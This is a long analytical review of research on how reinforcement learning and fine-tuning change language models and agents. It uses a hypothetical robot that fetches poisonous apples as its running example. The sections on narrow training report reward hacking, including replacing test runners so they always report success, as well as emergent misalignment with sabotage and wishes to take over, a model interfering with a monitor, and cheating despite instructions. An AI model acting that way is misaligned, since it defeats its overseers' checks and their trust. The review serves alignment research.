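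During SFT, Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of about 1,100 and then declined. Its accuracy under the old rule was still rising, so the usual signs of overfitting were absent. PPO then recovered part of the lost accuracy but never raised it above the earlier peak. PPO worked only when the team started it between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside that range, the rewards were too often the same for PPO to learn well.

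So if a comparison starts from the end of SFT, RL can appear to create a general skill when it is restoring one. The model would have done better under the new rule if SFT had stopped at checkpoint 140, but a developer would need to test on that rule to know when to stop.

### Cases in which RL forgets

RL can also cause noticeable forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images on a series of visual tasks. RL consistently did better than SFT, but the models still lost some ability on earlier tasks. Some answers were much further than others from what the model would have written before training on the current task, and this distance correlated strongly with forgetting. Training reinforced distant answers as much as nearby ones when both earned the same reward.

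SFT can do better than RL. In the experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3 model trained by SFT scored higher than the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark unlike the training data. Its examples came from a larger Qwen3 model and so suited it well. A Gemma model trained on examples from the same source forgot much more. The paper nevertheless argues that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples.

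A model can even lose abilities during RL on a single fixed set of problems. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracks problems that a model masters and then fails later in the same run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trace this to how RL selects its own training data. GRPO learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail, so the problems and answers it learns from keep changing as the model improves.

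To isolate this effect, the team saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them to train fresh copies of the starting model by SFT, one with the answers in their original order and another with them shuffled. They then measured how far, on average, each problem's final success rate fell below its best during training. The drop was larger with the original order in all six settings. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama on programming problems, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one.

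On-policy data may therefore have two opposite effects. It keeps each update close to what the model already does, but it also stops the model practising problems it has mastered. The experiment measures only the harm from the order of the data, because both copies learned by SFT. In the apple case, the model would get no practice in the caution about poison that it started with.

### Why broad benchmarks do not settle the apple case

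Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can answer a question or complete a task when asked, so a robot that knew about poison but delivered the apple anyway would lose no points on them. The household agents were similarly better at matching synonyms than at acting on them. Joshi and colleagues found a related difference among the benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable after training, and most of the loss came from tests that required the model to write code, solve maths problems, follow instructions or respond to unsafe requests.

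Averages can also hide a severe loss in one narrow area. *ReSI-Math* (2026) used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one maths problem at a time. When training returned to an earlier problem, the model's success on it rose from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but its success on a family of related problems fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23. The average over the full test set fell only from 80.2 to 78.5.

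A model's score on a general benchmark can even rise while it loses a specific ability. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used SFT to train a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The model's score on a general maths benchmark rose from 13% to 55%, but its recognition of true theorems fell from 27% to zero. Every training example had a counterexample, just as every apple in the robot's training is safe to take. RL then raised recognition to 66%, still without any true theorems in training, through a change in how the reward treated declining to answer. The case is not evidence against RL, since SFT caused the loss and RL repaired it.

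KL divergence on the new task, like the KL penalty in the apple calculation, cannot distinguish a robot that takes poisonous apples from one that leaves them, because no training prompt mentions poison. RL's tendency to find nearby solutions doesn't favour the safer robot either, because it applies only when several different answers earn the reward, and here the only rewarded action is to take the apple.

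In the experiment closest to the apple case, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a robot model to pick up a can. RL left its skill with drawers nearly intact, but opening a drawer doesn't conflict with a habit of picking up cans. A closer test would be to place the same can in front of the robot before and after RL and tell it to leave the can where it is.

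## Does narrow training give a model a narrow goal?

Narrow training can leave an agent pursuing a superficial feature of its task, but it can also change a language model's behaviour far outside the task. The first outcome suggests that the agent learns to pursue whichever feature was easiest to learn, regardless of what that feature means. The second suggests that the model still understands meaning, and that what the trained behaviour means affects how far the effects of training spread.

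In the first picture, the household robot delivers the poisonous apple because it has learned to pursue apples. In the second, the robot should stay careful, because any careful helper would fetch good apples.

### Agents that competently pursued the wrong thing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. Its agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent could still get past the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. Every reward in training had been correct, as in the apple case.

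The team's definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour τ must on average satisfy

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The first term is the probability of that behaviour if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. A robot that bumped into the furniture would not meet the definition, but one that skilfully found and delivered a poisonous apple would.

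Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. The levels already had many different layouts, but the agent also needed some in which the coin was not at the end. In the same way, training the robot in a thousand different kitchens would not help if every apple in them was good.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests.

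### Can training history predict what an agent will pursue?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such behaviour from an agent's training. They used PPO to train agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on one goal and then a second. The agents never encountered two objects at once during training. Brown and Young then placed each of 108 agents in 276 test environments, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts.

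Their choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(agent reaches A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

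Shape usually had more influence than colour, although the agent in the earlier maze had relied on colour. Features of an agent's first goal also kept some of their value after the agent trained on a second goal that lacked them.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal object's value until it reaches 1/τ, where τ now stands for a setting that controls how random the agent's choices remain. (In the apple calculation, a KL penalty of strength β similarly limits the rise to 1/β.) The table applies their formula to a simplified case in which all features are equally easy to learn and start with a value of zero. Values are in units of 1/τ.

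| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent has just trained on black crosses but would still favour a red one. The second stage strengthened "cross" without weakening "red". "Black" gained only half as much as it would have alone, because "cross" already supplied part of the value. Brown and Young also found that shared features grew stronger in their agents and limited how much new ones gained. But a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order accounts for little of the overall variation.

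These agents had no language and saw only pixels, and nothing outside the game had taught them what a coin or a cross was. The experiments are good evidence about how reward spreads across features, but they cannot show whether knowing what a feature means would limit that spread. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network.

### Language models in simple grids

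In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied a setting closer to the apple case. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. Some of the puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score that measures how well the agent did what the designers wanted.

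In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrows along the way. The models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0 out of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

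The reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour, so these results do not show goal misgeneralisation. The models were not ignoring a stated purpose, since the prompt never mentioned laps or safety. The starting models also scored too low to show much of a gap between the two scores. But the experiment does suggest that a language model's initial competence can hinder its learning. The models could read the grid well enough to find a nearby reward, and they settled on it before discovering anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and a longer record of past moves did not help.

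In Island Navigation, the observed reward matches what the designers wanted. The agent should reach a goal without entering the water, and it loses a point for each step. Entering the water ends the game, so an agent that drowned quickly lost fewer points than one that wandered. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, apparently treating it as the goal, but one run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the actual goal. Language models encode the fact that water can be dangerous, but the prompt did not describe the hazards, so it isn't clear that training on the reward overrode this knowledge.

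Good behaviour can come from a misunderstanding too. In another puzzle, a much larger Qwen3 model, which the researchers had not trained on these tasks, scored well for not resisting shutdown. It had mistaken the tile that shut it down for an item to collect.

A word's ordinary associations can also mislead a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests this was because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The chest-opening agent had learned a similar attraction to keys from reward alone.

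### When meaning carries bad behaviour further

In the best-known example of the second picture, Betley and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models to write insecure code. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples were simple coding tasks. When training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations, it is called emergent misalignment.

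*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the effects of narrow training in terms of characters. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional figures, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. A person who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious character.

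The best evidence for this explanation is that training on the same insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment when the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. The explicit request means that writing the code suggests obedience rather than malice. If the model had lost the meaning of its instructions, changing the request should have made no difference.

RL can have similar effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people.

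Later results are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but other misconduct varied greatly between tests and runs. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test about framing a colleague, but in 12.8% on average across six tests. In a second run of the same set-up, the rates were 39% and 10%. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also came to misbehave slightly more, so cheating may not explain all of the change.

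In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b by RL on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring, without giving the models any advance information about hacks. The models found many ways to cheat, such as replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. They also cheated more often in new settings, including a chess test, though they often tried one trick and then gave up. On the six tests of broader misconduct, the trained models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training.

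The two models can become broadly misaligned, as they did after SFT like that in Betley's experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that RL taught the models a collection of tricks without changing their general character. They also consider whether telling a model about hacks in advance leads it to connect cheating with malice. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment without the invented documents, when only the prompt described the hacks. Differences in models, tasks and length of training could also explain the results.

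### When good behaviour spreads

Rewarding good behaviour in one field can improve behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of compute. The first received ordinary RL data. For the second, the team replaced 5% of that data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about risk.

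The second model did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 40.0% and the ordinary model scored 13.6%.

A related experiment suggests that the reward mattered more than the conversations. The team trained two models on the same conversations from many fields, rewarding the first for good traits and the second for general helpfulness. The first improved significantly on seven of ten evaluations, and the second on none. The first model also refused more often, but when the team counted only the questions that neither it nor the ordinary model had refused, its answers were still better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

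The result is encouraging for the robot because it suggests that learning caution about medicines could make a model more careful with food. But the health reward depended on the meaning of the model's answers, unlike a reward for delivered apples. The health data was also a small part of a much broader mixture, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when training covers only one skill. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the evaluations may have tested some of the same traits in different settings.

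### An instruction that stopped working

One of Yudelson and Ivanov's side experiments resembles the apple case more closely than their main result does. Partway through training, they added a strongly worded prompt that forbade reward hacking, but they kept rewarding it. The prompt reduced cheating at first, but cheating soon rose again, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the prompt. In one of Golechha and colleagues' set-ups, models also learned to use hacks that the prompt told them not to use.

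RL had therefore made the models disregard an instruction that they had briefly followed. It probably didn't erase their understanding of the instruction, because their behaviour showed no general decline, although nobody asked them afterwards what the instruction meant. It is harder to tell whether the models didn't use the instruction at all or whether something else outweighed it, because a model's reasoning may not mention everything that influences it.

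Unlike the robot in the apple case, which never earned a point for a poisonous apple, these models earned reward by doing exactly what the prompt forbade. The experiment shows that reward can lead a model to disobey a clear instruction, but not that this happens when training never includes the forbidden act.

### What decides how the training spreads?

Pretrained knowledge makes the second picture possible but doesn't guarantee it. The maze agents had no way to learn that a coin matters more than the end of a level. A language model learns during pretraining that poison matters more than fast delivery, but training it to fetch good apples may not determine which kind of helper it becomes.

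A small calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose the model can simulate a careful helper, who delivers a good apple 90% of the time because they sometimes stop to check it, and a careless one, who delivers it 99% of the time. At first, the odds are 99 to 1 that it will act as the careful helper. If each rewarded delivery counts as evidence about which helper to be, then after n deliveries

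odds of the careless helper = (1/99) · (0.99/0.90)ⁿ.

The probability of the careless helper is about 6% after 20 deliveries, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100. If both helpers delivered good apples equally often, the probability would stay at 1%. Keeping a human-like character therefore protects the robot only if being careful doesn't reduce its reward. Marks and colleagues think that treating training purely as evidence is too strong, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

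How strongly RL changes a model should matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then tested them for general misalignment. The score fell by 0.36 for a model that had not been through RL, but by only 0.08 for the model rewarded for good traits. This suggests that RL can make good behaviour harder to remove, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reward for good traits was responsible, because a large amount of ordinary RL might have had the same effect.

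When a model reasons before acting, its understanding of the situation can also affect its behaviour through that reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained without a KL penalty tended to discuss the hack in their reasoning and became more misaligned on other tasks. With a stronger penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model often cheated while writing as if it were solving the problem honestly. The team suggests that it may have memorised the hack. If so, its behaviour depended little on what cheating means, and that meaning had less opportunity to affect other tasks. But discussing the hack is not enough to make misconduct spread, since GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment without becoming broadly misaligned.

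The effect of variety in training depends on what varies. Random coin positions helped the CoinRun agent because they separated the coin from the end of the level. Yudelson and Ivanov's varied tasks may have taught many separate tricks, each suited to a particular situation. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that a model that can't memorise one trick has to think about cheating each time. Nobody has varied the tasks while keeping the model, reward and amount of training the same, so the separate-tricks explanation remains a guess.

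### Would stronger reinforcement learning make models less human-like?

Some writers expect RL to weaken the second picture as developers use more of it. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as people would, whereas RL rewards whatever works, even if no person would do it. Marks and colleagues accept part of this argument. Networks that started with random weights have learned through RL to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. They expect that much more post-training would give RL more opportunity to produce such behaviour.

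A comment on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* cites reasoning models as a sign of this change, because they outperform the earlier GPT-4.5 with fewer parameters. The commenter concludes that simulating a clever person is no longer the easiest way to make a model more capable. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* goes much further, predicting that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will lie and steal whenever that serves its ends, unless someone invents new ways to prevent it.

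The main reply is that training tends to reuse what a model already has. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. A model that can already simulate people can easily earn reward for helpful conversation by simulating a helpful person, so it doesn't need to develop a new kind of agency. Many internal features found in pretrained models also keep similar meanings after post-training, but current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones.

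Marks and colleagues also say that their account did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They did not measure this, and they think the account could become much less useful in future. Research is also divided on whether post-training teaches models anything new. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

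The robot could deliver the poisonous apple whichever side is right. If RL had replaced its human-like reasoning, it might do so simply because deliveries earn reward. If it still behaved like a person, it might act like a careless person who doesn't read labels. Rewarding caution in other settings might correct that carelessness, as the health experiment suggests, but there is less reason to expect this to work on a robot that had learned only to pursue apples.

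## What protects general understanding during training?

Training a model on situations in which a word matters is the surest way to keep that word's effect on the model's behaviour. Most other safeguards limit how much the model changes overall, which can preserve its average ability but gives no special protection to a particular meaning, such as the danger implied by "poisonous".

### KL penalties

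Developers usually calculate a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a penalty cannot guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. The penalty pulls harder as training moves the log-odds further, both in the apple calculation and in the idealised form of RL that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses.

Some developers weaken this pull by periodically replacing the starting model in the formula with the current model, which is called resetting the reference. The earlier penalty of β = 1/3 stopped the rise in the tendency to fetch at 3, but each reset allows a further rise of 3. After two resets, the total rise could reach 9, and the robot would take 99% of poisonous apples instead of 29%.

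Others drop the penalty altogether. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 models removed it, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it. The usual reason for removing it is that it discourages a model from exploring new solutions. It also ties the model to the starting model's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this by splitting the divergence into three parts:

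KL(π₀ ‖ π) = KL between the two models' chances of being right + z₀ · KL among right answers + (1 − z₀) · KL among wrong answers,

where z₀ is the starting model's chance of being right. The first part discourages the model from becoming right more often, and the third preserves its particular mix of wrong answers. The paper's method, CoKL, penalises only the second part.

To test it, the researchers took Qwen3 models they had trained on maths and trained them further on chat. The table shows how much maths ability each penalty preserved. A score of 100 means no loss, and 0 means the same loss as with no penalty.

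| Penalty | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π₀), the usual direction | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The largest model's scores on the three maths tests fell 2.5 to 8 times as much with the usual penalty as with no penalty. Applying the penalty in the other direction worked better, probably because it penalises a model when it stops producing answers the starting model would have given. But CoKL also trains on the starting model's correct answers to a separate set of prompts, apparently the earlier maths problems. Removing that part lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 75 to 4, so most of the protection seems to come from training on the old task.

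CoKL would not help the robot if developers applied it only to good apples. When an apple is good, taking it is the only right action, so there is no mix of right answers to preserve.

Whether the usual penalty helps also depends on the task. Shen and colleagues found that it preserved most of a model's range of solutions in programming, where the starting model, given 64 attempts, could already solve nearly all the problems it would ever solve. In maths, where the starting model could not do this, models forgot more with the penalty than when they practised old solutions. At high learning rates, the penalty did not reliably stop training from collapsing. Chen and colleagues had also found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their experiments.

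### Rehearsal

Rehearsal mixes data for old abilities into the new training. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by alternating RL updates with updates that trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text.

Phan and colleagues adapted the idea to reasoning models that can read images. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on reasoning problems while replaying two other kinds of data, one about finding objects in pictures and one about reading text in them. Their method, RECAP, also adjusts how much each objective counts. For objective k, let μ be its average loss over the last W steps and μ′ its average over the W steps before that. RECAP calculates

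s_k = μ′/μ + σ/(μ + μ′),

where σ measures how much the loss varied over both periods. The weight of each objective is then

λ_k = K · exp(s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T),

where K is the number of objectives and T is set to 5. Once the model has learned to put its answers in the required format, for example, the loss for format stops changing and the objective loses weight.

The table compares RECAP with simpler methods on four of the nine benchmarks. "Equal replay" uses the same data without adjusting the weights.

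| Training | Finding regions (LISA) | Reading text (OCRBench v2) | Reasoning (MMMU-Pro) | Maths (MathVerse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Equal replay with KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the scores in the first two columns and raised the other seven. Equal replay restored the ability to find regions but reduced reasoning performance somewhat, and RECAP avoided that reduction. Adding a KL penalty to equal replay lowered eight of the nine scores.

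RECAP gives the least weight to an ability that the model is steadily losing, although Phan and colleagues describe the method as favouring objectives that are doing badly. For example, if one loss has halved between the two periods, a second has stayed the same and a third has doubled, their weights with T = 5 are about 1.19, 0.93 and 0.88. The replayed data probably provides most of the protection. It closely resembled the two abilities that had declined, so the experiment provides little evidence about abilities that were not rehearsed. RECAP also cut the model's reasoning from about 67 words per question to 27, which could matter for an agent that notices a warning only when it reasons at length.

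Shen and colleagues used a different kind of rehearsal. They stored the model's own correct answers during RL and added a small supervised loss on them, favouring problems that the model seldom solved. With this replay, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 41.3% on maths problems, compared with 34.4% after ordinary RL. Its success rate on each problem ended an average of 4.5 points below its peak during training, compared with 17.5 points with ordinary RL.

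This method could make the apple case worse. The robot's stored successes would all be deliveries of good apples, so practising them would strengthen its tendency to fetch.

Rehearsing the right scenes would help, but a small amount works slowly. Suppose that 5% of the training prompts show a poisonous apple, and a supervised loss there pulls the robot's probabilities towards the starting model's. With p and q as the chances of taking a good and a poisonous apple, the gradients are

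for a: 0.95 · p(1 − p) − 0.05 · (q − 0.02)

for c: −0.05 · (q − 0.02)

The chance of taking a poisonous apple still rises from 2% to about 29% before falling back. That peak is only slightly lower than the 32% reached when the robot learned from penalties. If half of the prompts show poisonous apples, the peak is about 8%. Unlike the penalty, the supervised correction stays strong when the robot takes nearly every poisonous apple.

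Rehearsal also requires suitable data. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) notes that replay for robot models needs the pretraining data, which a developer who downloads a finished model may not have.

### The model's own answers as targets

A model can supply its own training targets if a prompt makes it perform better than usual. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question x together with an example answer c, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the divergence

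KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)).

The student thus learns to answer as it would if it could see the example. In practice the team reversed the divergence, which worked better. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, because training became unstable when the two were identical.

The method depends on a teacher that is both good and close to the starting model. On a task about calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% with the matching example in its prompt. With the example, it diverged from the starting model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples by SFT.

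The team trained this model separately on three tasks. Each cell below gives its score on the new task, then its average on six older benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 65.5 | 42.9, 65.5 | 30.1, 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2, 53.4 | 63.2, 56.0 | 35.5, 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the starting model | 66.0, 60.2 | 63.1, 63.7 | 35.6, 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2, 64.5 | 70.6, 65.4 | 40.2, 65.4 |

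With self-distillation, the average score fell only slightly. After the chemistry training, however, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, a drop that is largely hidden in the average of 64.5.

The comparison may also overstate the advantage of self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its score on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues showed that choosing settings this way can greatly exaggerate how much forgetting SFT causes. The experiment did not include RL. Piskorz and colleagues isolated the effect of on-policy data in distillation and found that it made little difference to general ability, so the advantage here may come from the teacher.

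Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than SFT because the model was too weak to make good use of the examples. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from teachers that had been given a text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant that gives the teacher feedback such as error messages, which would suit tasks without example answers.

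The same technique could help a robot that knows about poison but doesn't act on that knowledge. A developer could give the teacher the reminder "check for danger first" and train the student to act the same way without the reminder. This would work only if the reminder makes the teacher leave the apple alone. If training had erased the meaning of "poisonous", the starting model would be a better teacher, as in the third row of the table. Nobody has tried either method on a case like this one, and both would need prompts that contain hazards.

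### Freezing weights and low-rank adapters

A frozen part of a model cannot forget anything, but the parts around it can still learn to ignore what it provides. Between freezing and full training lies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction has only 65,536 weights.

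In supervised training, LoRA sometimes prevents nearly all forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full training and 0.6% with LoRA. But the LoRA models learned less, and their final accuracy across all the tasks was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for the fully trained models.

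A fair comparison of forgetting has to account for how much each model learned. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at many learning rates. For every LoRA model in their GPT-2 experiments, they found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided they used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) as in pretraining. They found the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Well-known work from 2024 had reached the opposite conclusion, but it compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for the new task.

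*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA with both SFT and RL, and also tested orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the existing weights without adding to them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the change in points on the new subject, then the change in general ability.

| Subject and method | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, all weights | +15.3, −12.7 | +12.3, +1.7 |
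| Maths, LoRA | +7.2, −7.8 | +11.6, +1.3 |
| Maths, orthogonal | +11.6, −2.6 | +12.6, +1.9 |
| Medicine, all weights | +7.3, −12.6 | −0.1, −3.8 |
| Medicine, LoRA | +1.6, −10.9 | +0.7, −4.2 |
| Medicine, orthogonal | +2.3, −4.6 | +0.4, +0.3 |

With RL, LoRA preserved no more general ability than full training did. Orthogonal fine-tuning did best in that comparison, but *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings. Plain LoRA can still cause a lot of forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) raised accuracy on earlier material from 60.9% to 65.9% by adding a penalty for departing from the starting model.

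In the self-published book *What Broke & Why*, one practitioner, Verma (2026), reports a much larger benefit from LoRA in RL. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and tested it on AIME, a hard maths competition, letting it reason at length before answering. Its score fell from 0.458 to 0.222 with full training, but was 0.467 with LoRA. However, full training lasted 200 steps and the LoRA score is from step 100, so the difference may not be due to LoRA alone.

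LoRA can also make RL less effective. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), models trained with LoRA averaged 42.5% on reasoning tests, compared with 44.9% for full training. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, reached 46.6%, so this drop is avoidable.

A small correction could be enough to cause the harmful change in the robot. Sinii and colleagues obtained much of the benefit of RL on maths by adding a single vector, and a general tendency to take apples may be just as simple. LoRA may therefore offer some protection against erasure, but the robot can still learn a tendency that outweighs the warning.

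### Wider training

Developers can also train a model on a wider range of situations. Seth Herd argued for this in January 2026 in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay about how future AI systems might make good ethical decisions. Herd thinks it is too crude to class a situation as inside or outside the training distribution. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines is new, but it lies between familiar cases. A fork with six tines lies outside them in one respect, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, lies outside them in several.

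Herd distinguishes two ways of widening a training set: varying the context, such as the lighting or background, and varying the decisions the system must make. In the first, the robot might fetch good apples in a thousand kitchens. In the second, it would also encounter apples that it should leave. Only the second can make the reward depend on whether an apple is "poisonous". The contrastive loss that Aissi and colleagues used and the irrelevant detail that Liu, Guan and colleagues added to their environments are both of the first kind.

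Herd expects that adding a small share of unusual decisions to training would help and take few resources. But little research tests the idea on ethical decisions, so nobody knows how much it would help. It might also give false confidence by appearing to work until the stakes are highest. Herd's biggest worry is that the training might contradict itself. If most of a system's training rewards seeking power, and a few late examples teach it to say that it would never do so, a system that reasons well might conclude that the examples were wrong about its goals. Herd thinks the effects of wider training are more likely to last when that training is consistent with everything else the system learns.

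The robot could face a mild version of that conflict. If it were rewarded for every delivery, safe or not, a few examples of leaving poisonous apples behind would contradict thousands that rewarded taking whatever was there. Deducting points for unsafe deliveries removes the contradiction.

The earlier experiments with counterexamples support the idea, though the share needed varied widely. The CoinRun agent's failure became much rarer with 2% counterexamples, and 10% was enough for most of Shi and colleagues' models, but one of Cruz and colleagues' models learned the wrong rule even with 50%. Using counterexamples also requires someone to anticipate each hazard.

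### Which method suits which failure?

The table shows how each method relates to the three explanations for a bad delivery. No one has compared the methods on a case like the apple, so the entries are inferences from how the methods work and from the experiments above.

| Method | Meaning erased | Meaning unused | Meaning outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the new task | Some protection | Little effect | Limits the harm and the skill together |
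| Rehearsal of general text or questions | Protects what the material covers | Little effect unless the model has to act | Little effect unless the model has to act |
| Replay of successes on the new task | No protection | No effect | May make it worse |
| Self-distillation with a reminder | Helps only if the reminder explains the danger | Best suited | Helps if the reminder changes the action |
| Frozen weights | Protects the frozen part | No effect | No effect |
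| LoRA | Some protection | Little effect | Little effect |
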